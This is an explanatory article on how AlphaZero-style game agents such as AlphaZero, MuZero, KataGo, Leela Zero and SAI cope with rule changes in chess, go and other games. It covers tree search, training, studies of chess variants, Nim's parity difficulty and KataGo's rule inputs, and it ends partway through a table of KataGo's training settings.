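# How superhuman game-playing agents cope with small changes to the rules

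## How these agents learn, and where the rules enter

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, introduced AlphaZero in 2017. The program plays chess, go and shogi (Japanese chess) far better than any person, and it learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess, and KataGo, which plays go, are free programs of the same design.

Each of these programs trained under particular rules, but people sometimes play by different ones. Grandmasters have tried chess without castling, and go associations disagree about how to count the score. A rule variant is a game that differs from a familiar one in a few stated rules. How well a program copes with a rule variant depends largely on which parts of the program encode the old rules. A programmer can rewrite some of those parts in minutes, while others change only through more training.

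### Some rules of go and chess

Go has so few rules that Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* states them in ten lines. Black and White take turns putting a stone on an empty point of a 19×19 grid, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a block, and the empty points next to a block are its liberties. A player who fills a block's last liberty captures the block and removes it from the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

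Under area scoring, each player counts their own stones on the board plus the empty points that only their stones enclose. Territory scoring, used in Japan, counts enclosed points and captured stones instead, with almost the same result. White also receives komi, a fixed number of points that offsets Black's advantage of moving first. A komi of 7.5 is common, and the half point rules out ties.

Human Go players usually stop before the board is full, agree on which stones cannot avoid capture, and remove them. The unmodified Tromp-Taylor rules omit this step and count every stone left on the board after the last pass, so a player who passes before capturing the opponent's dead stones can lose a game they would otherwise have won.

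Another rule prevents endless repetition. Without it, two players could capture and recapture a single stone for ever in a shape called a ko. The simple ko rule forbids immediate recapture, and the broader superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position.

In chess, castling lets a player move the king two squares towards a rook and put that rook on the king's other side. Neither piece may have moved, the squares between them must be empty, and the king may not start in, pass through or land in check. Castling is the usual way to bring the king to safety. Stalemate is a draw that occurs when the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. Chess960 keeps the pieces but shuffles the back rank into one of 960 starting orders. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) remark in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* that this makes it infeasible to prepare openings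 at home.

### The network and the search

An AlphaZero-style agent combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position as input and returns a prior probability for each possible move, along with a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates the result. The policy network gives the priors and the value network gives the estimate, although in AlphaZero they are two branches of a single network.

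The search is a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by simulating lines of play. Each simulation starts from the current position and works its way down a tree of positions. At every position already in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + C · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average value estimate from all earlier simulations that went through this move.
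- P is the prior probability that the policy network gives to the move.
- N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position so far.
- n is the number of those simulations that took this particular move.
- C sets how strongly the search favours moves that it has tried little.

Q is the search's current estimate of the move's value. The rest of the formula is a bonus that is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and that shrinks each time a simulation takes the move.

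Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position and that C is 1.25. A familiar move has a prior of 0.5, 63 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its score is about 0.20. Another move has a prior of 0.01 and no visits. AlphaZero counts the Q of an untried move as 0, the value of a draw, according to the Leela Chess Zero project's *Alphazero Primer*. The untried move scores 0.125, so the search passes it over. With a prior of 0.02 it would score 0.25 and the next simulation would try it, so a small difference in priors can decide whether a move is searched.

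In practice, C rises slowly with the number of visits, N. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives its formula for MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, as 1.25 plus the logarithm of (N + 19,653)/19,652. C is about 1.29 after 800 visits and about 3 after 100,000, so very long searches explore more widely. Charles University's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021) notes that no AlphaZero paper explains why C increases.

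When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program stores the priors for later simulations and uses the value estimate to update Q and n for every move that led to the position. If the game is over at that position, the program uses the true result instead of an estimate. After a set number of visits, it plays the move the search visited most.

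Search makes a trained network much stronger. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's go-only predecessor, with and without search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the full program rated 5,185. The bare network, which played the move with the highest prior, rated 3,055. If the rules change, the search can follow the new ones as soon as a programmer supplies them, but the priors and values that guide it still come from the old game.

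### From search results to training targets

Because the search usually finds better moves than the policy network suggests by itself, its results can serve as lessons for the network. AlphaZero starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and so plays random moves. It plays whole games against itself, with a new search at every turn; this is self-play. In training it makes 800 simulations per move, and for variety it sometimes picks a move in proportion to the visits instead of taking the most visited one. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, written π, and the final result of the game, z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to make this quantity smaller:

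(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's value estimate for the position and p is its list of priors. The squared difference shrinks as v approaches the actual result. The term with the logarithm is lowest when the priors match the visit shares. The remaining term, scaled by c, keeps the weights from growing large. Over time the network learns to produce immediately what used to take 800 simulations. The next search then starts from better priors and values, and its results become the next targets.

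*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, published the full results in December 2018. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 champion program, and 61% of its go games against AlphaGo Zero. It examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for go. Because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the self-play games, the chess run alone used about 45,000 chip-hours.

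The team trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess had never been trained on go. The algorithm and architecture were the same for every game, as were nearly all the settings.

### Where the rules sit

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first AlphaZero paper, lists all the knowledge of the games that the team built in. Most of it is rules, and much of that is in the simulator, ordinary code that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. The search uses the simulator to work out where each move leads, whether the game has ended and who has won. If a programmer deletes castling from the simulator, the simulated lines no longer include it.

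The network assigns a prior probability to every move its output can express, legal or not. The program then uses a separate list of legal moves to set the priors of illegal moves to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to one. A programmer can forbid a move just by removing it from the list. Adding a move is just as quick, but its prior then comes from weights that were never trained on it.

Rules also shape the format of the network's input and output. AlphaZero's chess network receives 119 grids of 8×8 numbers. Most show where the pieces are now and where they were over the previous seven moves; four show which castling rights remain, and others count repetitions and moves without progress. The output has room for 4,672 moves, which is 73 kinds of move from each of 64 squares: 56 straight or diagonal moves of one to seven squares, eight knight moves, and nine ways to promote a pawn to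 something other than a queen. If a rule variant let pawns advance two squares from any rank, the output could already express that, since two squares forward is among the 56. But it has no place for a new piece that leaps three squares one way and one square sideways. The programmer would have to add outputs for its moves, and the added part of the network would start out untrained.

The rules determined every game these agents trained on and every result they learned to predict, but no one can point to a rule in the weights. Silver and colleagues note, for example, that AlphaGo Zero's network does not take komi as an input, so the komi used in training is built into its value estimates. A programmer can change komi in the scoring code by editing one number, but the value network's estimates for close positions will still reflect the old komi.

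KataGo had the same problem after a real rules correction. Around the start of 2021, its developers fixed a mismatch between their formal rules and the Japanese rules in an unusual position with two kos. Networks from before the fix could still misjudge such positions in the corrected program, so the developers warn on KataGo's rules page that "the version and the net both need to be up-to-date". Not every rule change has this effect. The developers also expect that a network trained under simple ko would work unmodified if the program banned one rare repeating sequence, in which a player gives up two stones and takes one back. They have expertise but no measurement to support this, though it is plausible for a rule that seldom decides a game. AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring and played its evaluation games under Chinese rules.

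MuZero learns a model of the game from play and searches inside that model, instead of using a simulator as AlphaZero does. Its search uses the real rules only to find the legal moves in the current position. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at go. If the rules changed to ban castling, a programmer could stop MuZero from castling on its next move, but deeper in the tree the search could still simulate castling until further training removed it. AlphaZero relies more on human input, but its simulator makes it easier to correct.

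### Kinds of rule change, and four responses

Rule changes differ in which of these places they touch.

| What changes | Example | What a programmer edits | What the old weights bring to the new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Chess960 | The set-up and the castling code | Familiar piece movement, little experience of the new openings |
| Board size | Go on a 13×13 board | The grid, and the network's input and output | Local patterns of stones, but final layers of the wrong size |
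| Scoring constant | Komi of 0.5 instead of 7.5 | One number | Value estimates that are wrong in close games |
| How a piece moves | Pawns may advance two squares from any rank | The simulator and the list of legal moves | Untrained priors for the new moves, and values that ignore the new threats |
| Goal of the game | Stalemate counts as a win | The code that scores a finished game | Value estimates that treat some won endings as draws |

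The amount of code a rule change requires is a poor guide to how much trouble it will cause an agent. Making stalemate a win in chess takes about one line, but it changes the value of many endgames that players have always considered draws. Changing the board size is awkward because of how the network is built. Most layers of AlphaGo Zero's network slide 3×3 filters across the board and would work on a grid of any size, but the last policy layer has exactly 362 outputs, one for each point of a 19×19 board and one for the pass.

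Developers who want a strong player for a rule variant have four options. The first is to retrain from scratch, discarding the old weights and training new ones through self-play under the new rules, as Tomašev and colleagues did for nine altered forms of chess. Nothing learned from the old game carries over, but each variant requires a full training run.

Developers can instead train one network on games played under many rules, giving it the current rules as part of its input. KataGo lets its user set the board size, komi, scoring details, and whether a player may make a move that removes several of their own stones. The network needs no further training to handle a change within the range it trained on, but the developers must have anticipated that change.

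Fine-tuning means training the existing network further on the new game, in the hope that much of what the network has already learned is still useful and that the rest will not interfere with the new training.

The simplest response to a rule change is to keep using the trained network. The programmer updates the simulator and the list of legal moves, leaves the network's weights alone, and relies on the search to make up for their errors. Researchers call this zero-shot use. The risk is that the new rules lead to positions that are out of distribution, meaning unlike those common in the training data. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, point out that AlphaZero is normally used on the assumption that the environment will not change after training. They also note that, with enough simulations, its search would eventually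 compensate for the network's errors. A real game allows only a limited number of simulations per move, so the search needs to do this quickly.

### Three senses of "general"

Calling such programs general can mean different things. A general method is a learning procedure that works on many games. A general network is one set of trained weights that plays many games. A general system is a whole product, including its tools, that handles many games.

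AlphaZero is strong evidence for a general method. Earlier champion chess programs relied on evaluation rules that experts had written and tuned by hand, and AlphaZero replaced these with one procedure that also worked for shogi and go. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) places such self-play methods at the end of a path from narrow intelligence to "somewhat more general intelligence", which is a fair description of the methods. AlphaZero is not evidence for a general network, because it used three networks, each of which played only one of the games. A program that let users choose among the three would be a modestly general system, but it would still contain no general network.

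DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), does not distinguish these senses when it calls the program "a single system" that taught itself three games. It also concedes that AI systems with very high skill at one task often fail on "even slightly modified tasks", and presents AlphaZero's mastery of three games as an important step towards overcoming that. The three-game result does not test whether AlphaZero can cope with slight modifications, because chess and go are not slight modifications of each other, and in the 2018 matches each network played only the game on which it had trained.

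## Retraining from scratch: AlphaZero on nine altered forms of chess

In 2020 Tomašev and colleagues tested AlphaZero on nine variants of chess, each of which changes one rule and keeps the same board, pieces and starting position. Vladimir Kramnik, one of the four authors and world champion from 2000 to 2007, thought that prepared openings had come to matter too much in professional chess. People would need years of play to learn how a new rule affects the game, and the team hoped to use AlphaZero to get a first answer within a day.

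| Variant | Rule change |
|---|---|
| No castling | Neither player may castle |
| No castling (10) | Neither player may castle in the first ten moves |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never advance two squares |
| Stalemate wins | A player who stalemates the opponent wins |
| Torpedo | Pawns may advance one or two squares from anywhere |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from their second or third rank |
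| Pawn-back | Pawns may step back one square, as far as their starting rank |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also step one square sideways |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces |

Two of the variants also needed a change to the fifty-move rule, which in ordinary chess lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Moving pawns backward or sideways could delay that draw indefinitely, so the team stopped such moves from restarting the count.

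For each variant, and for ordinary chess as a comparison, the team trained a new network from scratch using the same settings. Training ran for 1 million steps, with 4,096 positions in each step and AlphaZero's usual 800 simulations per move. Each trained network then played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. To avoid repeating nearly the same game, the program chose moves at random for the first 20 plies (a ply is one move by one player), favouring those its search had visited more often. After that it always played its first choice.

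### How the games changed

White's score in the table below counts a win as one point and a draw as half a point. The last column gives the team's estimate of a knight's value in pawns.

| Variant | White's score, one minute | Draws, one second | Draws, one minute | Knight, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 50.8% | 88.2% | 97.9% | 3.05 |
| No castling | 51.3% | 84.4% | 96.8% | 2.97 |
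| No castling (10) | 50.4% | 90.0% | 98.5% | 3.14 |
| Pawn one square | 50.3% | 88.9% | 98.8% | 2.95 |
| Stalemate wins | 51.1% | 86.1% | 97.1% | 2.95 |
| Torpedo | 54.0% | 71.9% | 89.4% | 2.25 |
| Semi-torpedo | 50.9% | 81.0% | 96.4% | 2.72 |
| Pawn-back | 50.1% | 91.6% | 99.0% | 2.65 |
| Pawn-sideways | 50.5% | 88.2% | 98.0% | 1.80 |
| Self-capture | 50.8% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 3.10 |

Torpedo chess differed most from ordinary chess at one minute per move. White won 93 of the 1,000 games and Black won 13, compared with 18 and 3 in ordinary chess. The other differences at that speed were small, and Tomašev and colleagues calculated how far to trust them. They first treated every mix of wins, draws and losses as equally likely, then updated on the games and calculated the probability that a variant had a lower draw rate than ordinary chess. This probability was 95% for semi-torpedo, 93% for no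 castling and 87% for counting stalemate as a win. These figures account for luck in a limited number of games but not for luck in training, which could matter when a comparison rests on one network per variant.

In every variant, more thinking time produced more draws. The team took this as a hint that perfect play leads to a draw in all of them, as most experts believe it does in ordinary chess, and that some variants are harder to play well.

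The networks often used the new moves. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the team's 2022 journal article, reports that in the one-minute games, 94% of torpedo games contained a two-square advance that ordinary chess forbids, and in 21% of them a pawn became a queen that way. Every pawn-sideways game contained a sideways pawn move, and such moves made up 12% of all moves. Self-captures appeared in 42% of the games that allowed them and usually removed a pawn that stood in the way. In the variant where stalemate wins, it ended 31% of the decisive games, but that figure overstates its importance, because a player with a king and queen against a lone king can force either stalemate or checkmate, and AlphaZero's training favoured neither.

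To estimate what pieces are worth, the team fitted a much simpler formula to the one-second games. It predicts the result using only the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Each piece's value is its weight in the formula divided by the weight of a pawn. For ordinary chess this gave 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen, close to the values that beginners learn. In pawn-sideways chess a rook was worth 2.99 and a queen 5.92. Since these values are measured in pawns, the lower numbers mean that pawns are stronger in this variant. AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns there, which would usually be a mistake in ordinary chess.

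The policy networks' priors show that opening play shifted too. On move one, the network trained on ordinary chess gives 38% of its probability to advancing the queen's pawn two squares, while the torpedo network gives that move 66%. In pawn-one-square chess, four quiet pawn moves together get 60% of the probability, compared with 13% in ordinary chess.

Priors also yield a count of the moves that a network treats as serious candidates:

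m = exp(−Σ p log p)

Here p runs over the priors of all legal moves. If three moves have a prior of one third each, m is 3, and if one move has nearly all the probability, m is close to 1. Extending the calculation to the first 20 plies gives about 2.6 trillion plausible openings for ordinary chess and 1.0 trillion without castling. Pawn-one-square chess has fewer legal moves than ordinary chess but about 32,000 times as many plausible openings. With such slow pawns, neither side can threaten much early on, so many moves are about equally good.

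A rule change can also make one opening much worse with little effect on the others. The Chigorin Defence is a slightly unusual reply to the queen's pawn, in which Black brings out a knight early. Starting from that opening at one second per move, White won 197 of 1,000 games under ordinary rules and 720 of 1,000 when pawns could move sideways. White's overall score in pawn-sideways chess was close to its score under ordinary rules, so an average over all openings can hide large changes in individual ones.

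### Chess without castling

Removing just one move, castling, changed how AlphaZero played from the start of the game. Without castling, a player needs several turns to shelter the king and bring a rook into play, and has to decide when to make those moves.

Kramnik, who studied the games for the paper, gives the example of White opening by pushing the pawn in front of the king's bishop two squares. This is a poor first move in ordinary chess, but when castling is illegal it clears a square for the king. White can then do in three moves what castling does in one: the king steps onto that square, the rook slides across behind it, and the king steps to where castling would have put it.

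AlphaZero found other ways to get its king to safety. In its main line after a queen's-pawn opening, White moves the king one square sideways on move 8 and advances the pawn in front of the king's rook two squares on move 10. The king now stands between that rook and the other pieces, so the rook's best way out is up the edge of the board, behind its own pawn. The king reaches a sheltered square on move 18. In the main line after a king's-pawn opening, Black also advances the pawn in front of the king's rook, then walks the king to safety in two steps.

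The ban also removed one of Black's most reliable defences. The ordinary network strongly favours meeting the king's-pawn opening with the Berlin Defence, which Kramnik used to hold off Garry Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match. White's main reply is to castle. Without castling, the defence loses its purpose, and the network spreads its probability over many other lines. The number of plausible 20-ply continuations after the king's-pawn opening rose from 20 billion to 810 billion. The number fell from 6.8 trillion to 2.2 trillion after a quieter first move with the king's knight.

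Because both kings stay exposed for longer without castling, Kramnik saw more games in which both sides attacked at once, and he gave more weight to active pieces and the initiative. He found that late middlegames and endgames looked the same as before, which makes sense because castling mostly matters early in the game. Much of what an ordinary chess network has learned should therefore remain true without castling, although this study did not test that.

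The grandmasters Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played a match without castling in London in December 2019, and thirteen strong young Indian players held a no-castling tournament in Chennai the next month. Shah (2020) reported in *The first ever no castling chess tournament results in 89 decisive games* that only 3 of the tournament's 27 games were drawn. In one game D. Gukesh, playing Black, followed a well-known opening and reached a position that would have favoured him under ordinary rules. But his king was stuck in the centre, and Arjun Kalyan sacrificed a bishop to open lines towards it and won. Tomašev and colleagues checked the game with AlphaZero, which rated a different plan higher as early as White's fourth move. White's knight had gone to its usual square, where it blocked a pawn move that would have helped to shelter the king.

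The Chennai players had five minutes each per game plus three seconds a move, and readers of Shah's report objected that fast games rarely end in draws anyway. Stronger players competed in later events in Dortmund. Viswanathan Anand beat Kramnik there in 2021 with one win and three draws (ChessBase, *A successful experiment*, 2021). In 2022 Anand tied for first with Dmitrij Kollars, who took the title because he had won more games (Sparkassen Chess Trophy, *Kollars and Eljanov win intense tournaments*, 2022). The 2023 event gave each player 90 minutes for the first 40 moves. The final scores and the round-by-round account in *Caruana Edges Out Kramnik In No Castling Masters Dortmund* (Rodgers, 2023) imply that at least 8 of the 12 games had a winner. Fast play cannot explain that result, though the players' unfamiliarity with the variant might. Kramnik expected the extra wins to last only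 until players had worked out the new openings.

AlphaZero drew 96.8% of its no-castling games at one minute per move, so its draw rate clearly does not predict the human one. Tomašev and colleagues suggested only that variants with more wins in AlphaZero's games would also have more wins among people. The human events fit that idea but cannot confirm it, because none of them had the same players also play ordinary chess under the same conditions.

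### Playing strength and what the study leaves open

No other strong program played these variants, so the team could not test their networks against an outside opponent. Kramnik judged the quality of play from the games. Beyond that, the team assumed that the networks were about equally strong, because the rule changes were small and the training was identical. They acknowledge that adjusting the settings for longer games or more legal moves might improve play in some variants, but they chose not to because they thought it would take a lot of work without changing the main conclusions.

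Differences in strength between the networks could affect the results. If the torpedo network were slightly weaker than the ordinary one because each position offers more moves to learn about, it would make more mistakes, and some of the extra wins in torpedo would come from those mistakes rather than from the rule itself. This probably does not explain all of torpedo's large lead, but it could explain the small differences lower down the table.

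The nine runs are good evidence that the method is general. The same procedure with the same settings produced play that impressed a former world champion in every variant, and nobody had to specify the value of a pawn under the new rules. But each network only played the variant it had trained on. A match between the no-castling network and the ordinary network, with castling forbidden to both, would have given the team an opponent to test against and shown how well an already trained network plays under a new rule.

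The nearest thing in the paper is a comparison of opening priors. The team sampled openings from a variant's network and measured how much less likely the ordinary network considered them:

D = average of [log p(opening) − log q(opening)]

In this formula, p is the probability under the variant's own network and q is the probability under the ordinary one. D was 2.5 when stalemate counts as a win, 13.2 without castling and 20.3 when pawns move one square at a time. A value of 13.2 means that the ordinary network typically gives a no-castling opening about one 500,000th of the probability that the no-castling network gives it. Part of that gap is harmless, because the ordinary network assigns some probability to castling, which the program would redistribute among the legal moves in actual play. The comparison also covers only openings and uses the networks' probabilities before any search,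 so it doesn't show how many games the ordinary network would lose.

### The cost of starting again

*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* uses the hardware and training configuration from the 2018 AlphaZero paper, in which self-play for chess took about 45,000 chip-hours. At that rate, nine variants would take roughly 400,000 chip-hours. Few groups outside large companies could afford that, which is one reason to look for cheaper methods such as fine-tuning, or to use engines that already support a variant, as Leela Chess Zero does for Chess960.

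Training an agent for a smaller game takes far less computation. WallGo is a new board game popularized by the 2025 Netflix series *The Devil's Plan*. In the two-player version, each side has four stones on a 7×7 board. On every turn, a player moves one stone up to two squares or leaves it in place, then builds a wall beside it. The game ends when walls completely separate the two sides, and the player whose stones enclose more squares wins. In *WallZero*, Chen, Arjonilla and colleagues (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style agent for the game on four consumer graphics cards. Their strongest network took about 950 GPU-hours, plus 456 for a smaller network whose games it first learned from, which comes to about two weeks on four cards.

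In June 2026 the team reported that WallZero had won all eight of its games against two professional go players, one of them ranked 9-dan, the highest professional grade. The result shows that the agent is good, but the professionals had played only a few practice games of WallGo, so it is still unclear how the agent would do against a WallGo expert. The game may not have any experts yet.

WallZero also had more human help than AlphaZero. Besides the positions of stones and walls, its input included hand-made grids showing who controls each area and which squares each player can reach in one turn. In a tournament among four small networks with equal training time, adding the reachability grids raised a network's average win rate from 27% to 79%. A larger network might have worked out reachability by itself, but developers who retrain for a new game may still have to understand something about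 the game.

### Self-play as a way to test rules

Game designers can use such agents to test rules before people play by them. In WallGo, players can place all eight stones themselves or start with four already on the board, as the contestants did on television. Chen and colleagues had WallZero play itself 5,000 times each way. The first player won 53.6% of games in the free version and 50.4% in the television version, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, so the television version is fairer, at least between these agents. The network trained on the free version gave almost no probability to the four preset squares, so it would have been very unlikely to choose the fairer layout itself.

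The chess study also tested an old proposal to reduce draws by counting stalemate as a win. In AlphaZero's games, the change cut the number of draws by 2.4% at one second per move and by 0.8% at one minute per move. Kramnik concluded that players can nearly always defend without relying on stalemate, and that the change would have little effect among top players. Testing this with people would have taken thousands of serious games.

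This use depends on the agent playing well. If self-play fails to find the best strategy, as happens in some games, the agent's results reflect its own weaknesses as much as the rules.

### Nim, a simple game that the method learns badly

Nim has even fewer rules than go. Two players take turns removing as many counters as they like from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

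Suppose every heap in Nim has one counter. The player to move wins, by taking the last counter, if the number of heaps is odd, and loses if it is even. If one spot that may or may not hold a heap is covered, you can't tell from the other heaps who is winning, whereas someone who sees most of a chessboard can usually make a fair guess. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, argue that this dependence on parity makes Nim so hard for a neural network. Networks learn well when part of the right answer is already useful, and in a parity problem it is not. Self-play adds to the difficulty because early games between weak players often attach the wrong result to a position.

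Larger heaps need several parity checks at once. Write each heap as a sum of 8s, 4s, 2s and 1s, as in this position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The player to move can win if any column has an odd number of ones, and does so by making every column even. Here only the heap of 9 has a one in the 8s column, so the player must take counters from that heap. The other four heaps have an odd number of ones only in the 2s column, so the heap of 9 must become 2. The only winning move is to take seven counters from it.

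Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style agent on five-heap Nim, starting from heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. In the starting position, its policy network assigned 97.9% probability to the correct move, removing the whole heap of 9. In the position in the table, which differs from the start by only two counters, the network assigned 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. The value network correctly rated that move as hopeless, but the search still did not find the winning move. After more than 4 million simulations, it had visited the winning move only about nine times because the move's prior was too small.

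The agents did worse on larger games. The value network could tell winning positions from losing ones 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% of the time with six, and about half the time with seven, which is no better than chance. The policy network was also hardly better than random on seven heaps. Yet the agents' ratings against earlier versions of themselves had risen during training, so a developer who watched only those ratings would have seen progress.

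Two further experiments by Zhou and Riis help to locate the problem. In the first, they replaced the networks with tables that store a separate entry for every position. On five heaps, the table of moves became about twice as accurate as the policy network, which suggests that the search and self-play were working and the network was the weak part. In the second, they changed the rules so that one player could take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps, and the other only from the second and fourth. Parity no longer matters in this version, because the best plan is always to take one counter and save the rest for later turns. The agent learned this plan within ten rounds of training. Because the altered game is so much easier than Nim, this success mainly rules out a fault in the program and is weaker evidence about parity in particular.

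Parity also matters in some chess endgames, where the player who has to move is at a disadvantage. Zhou and Riis built such a position to imitate a small game of Nim and tested Leela Chess Zero on it. The policy network gave a 50.4% probability to a losing pawn move, but the value network identified the right one, and the search switched to it after a few simulations. In chess, one part of the program can usually make up for another, but on seven-heap Nim neither network gives the search any guidance.

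Zhou and Riis acknowledge that these results do not prove that AlphaZero's method cannot master Nim. Their agents were small and used 50 to 100 simulations per move in training, compared with AlphaZero's 800. They tried only one type of network, which reads the heaps in order even though the order doesn't matter, and they left newer versions of the search for later work. Still, a person who knows the column trick can play perfectly with any number of heaps, while these agents were already guessing when there were seven.

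## Engines built for many rules: KataGo and Leela Chess Zero

Go players often switch between rule sets. Professional games use a komi of 6.5 or 7.5, many people play on smaller boards, and a weaker player often takes a handicap, so Black starts with extra stones. Retraining a program for every combination would be impractical. Developers of free go and chess engines have instead tried to prepare one network for many rules, and people have used these engines for years.

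### Leela Zero and its fixed komi

Leela Zero is a free go program that follows the published design of AlphaGo Zero. Volunteers' computers played millions of self-play games to train it, all with a komi of 7.5. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018), co-written by Leela Zero's author, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, describes the drawbacks. The program was unsuitable for games with a komi of 6.5, played handicap games badly, and wasted points when it was ahead, often winning by a small margin.

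The trouble with handicaps and wasted points comes from the value network, which estimates only the chance of winning. A program that gives a large handicap starts far behind, so the estimate is close to a certain loss whatever it plays. A move that recovers ten points is then rated hardly better than one that recovers none, and the search has little basis for choosing between them. When the program is far ahead, the estimate is close to a certain win, so a move that wastes points is rated hardly worse than one that keeps them.

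Users tried to work around this. In a 2018 forum thread, *Experimental LeelaZero*, they discussed modified versions with an adjustable komi. One user reported that such a version had given a top professional four handicap stones and won. Another posted a game so bad that he wondered whether a beginner had taken over the account.

Training the network to predict the margin in points, instead of the winner, is not a full solution, because the search averages the predicted margins and can therefore favour a reckless move. Suppose one move wins by half a point for certain, while another wins by 60 points one time in ten and otherwise loses by 3. The second move averages 3.3 points, so the search would choose it and lose nine games out of ten.

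SAI, a modified version of Leela Zero, keeps the chance of winning as its goal but makes that chance depend on komi. Its network returns two numbers, α and β, in place of the usual value estimate, and the program calculates:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

- α is the expected lead on the board, in points, for the player to move.
- β sets how sharply the chance of winning changes with each point. It is small early in the game and large when the score is nearly settled.
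- k is the komi, which counts as positive if White is to move and negative if Black is.
- x is a number of imaginary bonus points, normally 0.

If Black is to move and the network returns an α of 9 and a β of 1, Black's chance of winning is 82% with a komi of 7.5, 92% with a komi of 6.5, and 38% with a komi of 9.5. A single network evaluation is enough to calculate the chance for every komi. The program can also set x so that a lopsided position looks closer to even, which makes the values of good and bad moves clearly different again.

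Training this network is harder than training an ordinary one, because each game produces a single result at a single komi and the network has two numbers to learn. Playing millions of games at each komi would take too much computation, and games that start with an extreme komi are unnatural. Morandin and colleagues instead made some games branch. After a game ends, the server may pick a position from it in which one side was well ahead, change the komi to cancel the lead, and start a new game from there. The new game is even and starts from a position that arose naturally, and its komi can be very different from 7.5.

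On a 7×7 board, where the fair komi is known to be 9, the best networks' estimate for the empty board was about 9. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) then matched three strong networks against a much weaker one on 9×9 boards and shifted the komi against the strong side. The strong networks won 97% of games with no handicap, 84% when they gave up 4 points, 64% at 6 points and 16% at 8. SAI also beat a professional-level human player after giving up 6 points.

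These results show that SAI can play with a handicap, but not how much its new design helps. A fixed-komi network of similar strength might also have beaten the weak network after giving up a few points, but the handicap matches did not include one. The strong results also came on a small board. According to the SAI project's page, its 9×9 play was superhuman, but on 19×19 it would be "quite weak for many months".

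### How KataGo takes in the rules

While SAI changed the network's output, David Wu changed both the output and the input when he built KataGo at the trading firm Jane Street. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a network that receives 18 grids showing the stones and some facts about them, plus ten numbers that describe the game as a whole. One number is the komi, two identify the ko rule, one shows whether players may remove their own stones, and one shows whether the komi and the board size make an even or an odd score likely. The rest record recent passes. The network can therefore give the same position different priors and a different value estimate under different rules.

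To handle many board sizes, KataGo replaces AlphaGo Zero's fixed-size final policy layer with a filter that runs over the board and produces a prior for each point, so a 9×9 board gets 81 priors and a 19×19 board gets 361. A small separate layer supplies the prior for passing.

The filters raise a difficulty of their own, because each one covers only a few neighbouring points and has no direct information about the rest of the board. Wu dealt with this by adding global pooling. At several places in the network, a pooling layer takes each grid of intermediate numbers and computes three summaries of it:

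1. the average over the whole board
2. that average multiplied by (b − 14)/10, where b is the width of the board
3. the largest number on the grid

The network then uses these summaries to adjust its numbers at every point of the board, so a ko fight in one corner can affect the priors in another.

The second summary accounts for the board's width, which the network needs because the same average can mean different things on boards of different sizes. If a grid holds +1 for each point the player to move will own and −1 for each point the opponent will own, an average of 0.05 means a lead of about 4 points on a 9×9 board, which has 81 points, and about 18 points on a 19×19 board. In the part of the network that estimates the result, Wu replaced the largest number with another version of the average that depends on the square of the width, since scores grow with the area of the board.

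Global pooling also helped on a single board size. A version that Wu trained without most of it needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength on 19×19 boards.

### What KataGo trained on

An input for komi is useless if the komi never changes in training, so KataGo varied the rules from one self-play game to the next. These were the settings for the main run in Wu's paper:

| Setting | Training games |
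|---|---|
| Board size | 19×19 in half of the games after the first two days; otherwise 9×9 to 18×18, with larger boards more common |
| Komi | Usually within 3 points of 7, but spread ten times as widely in 5% of games |
| Repetition | Two versions of the superko rule, equally often |
| Removing one's own stones | Legal in half of the games |
| Handicap | Up to three free moves for Black, in 5% of games |

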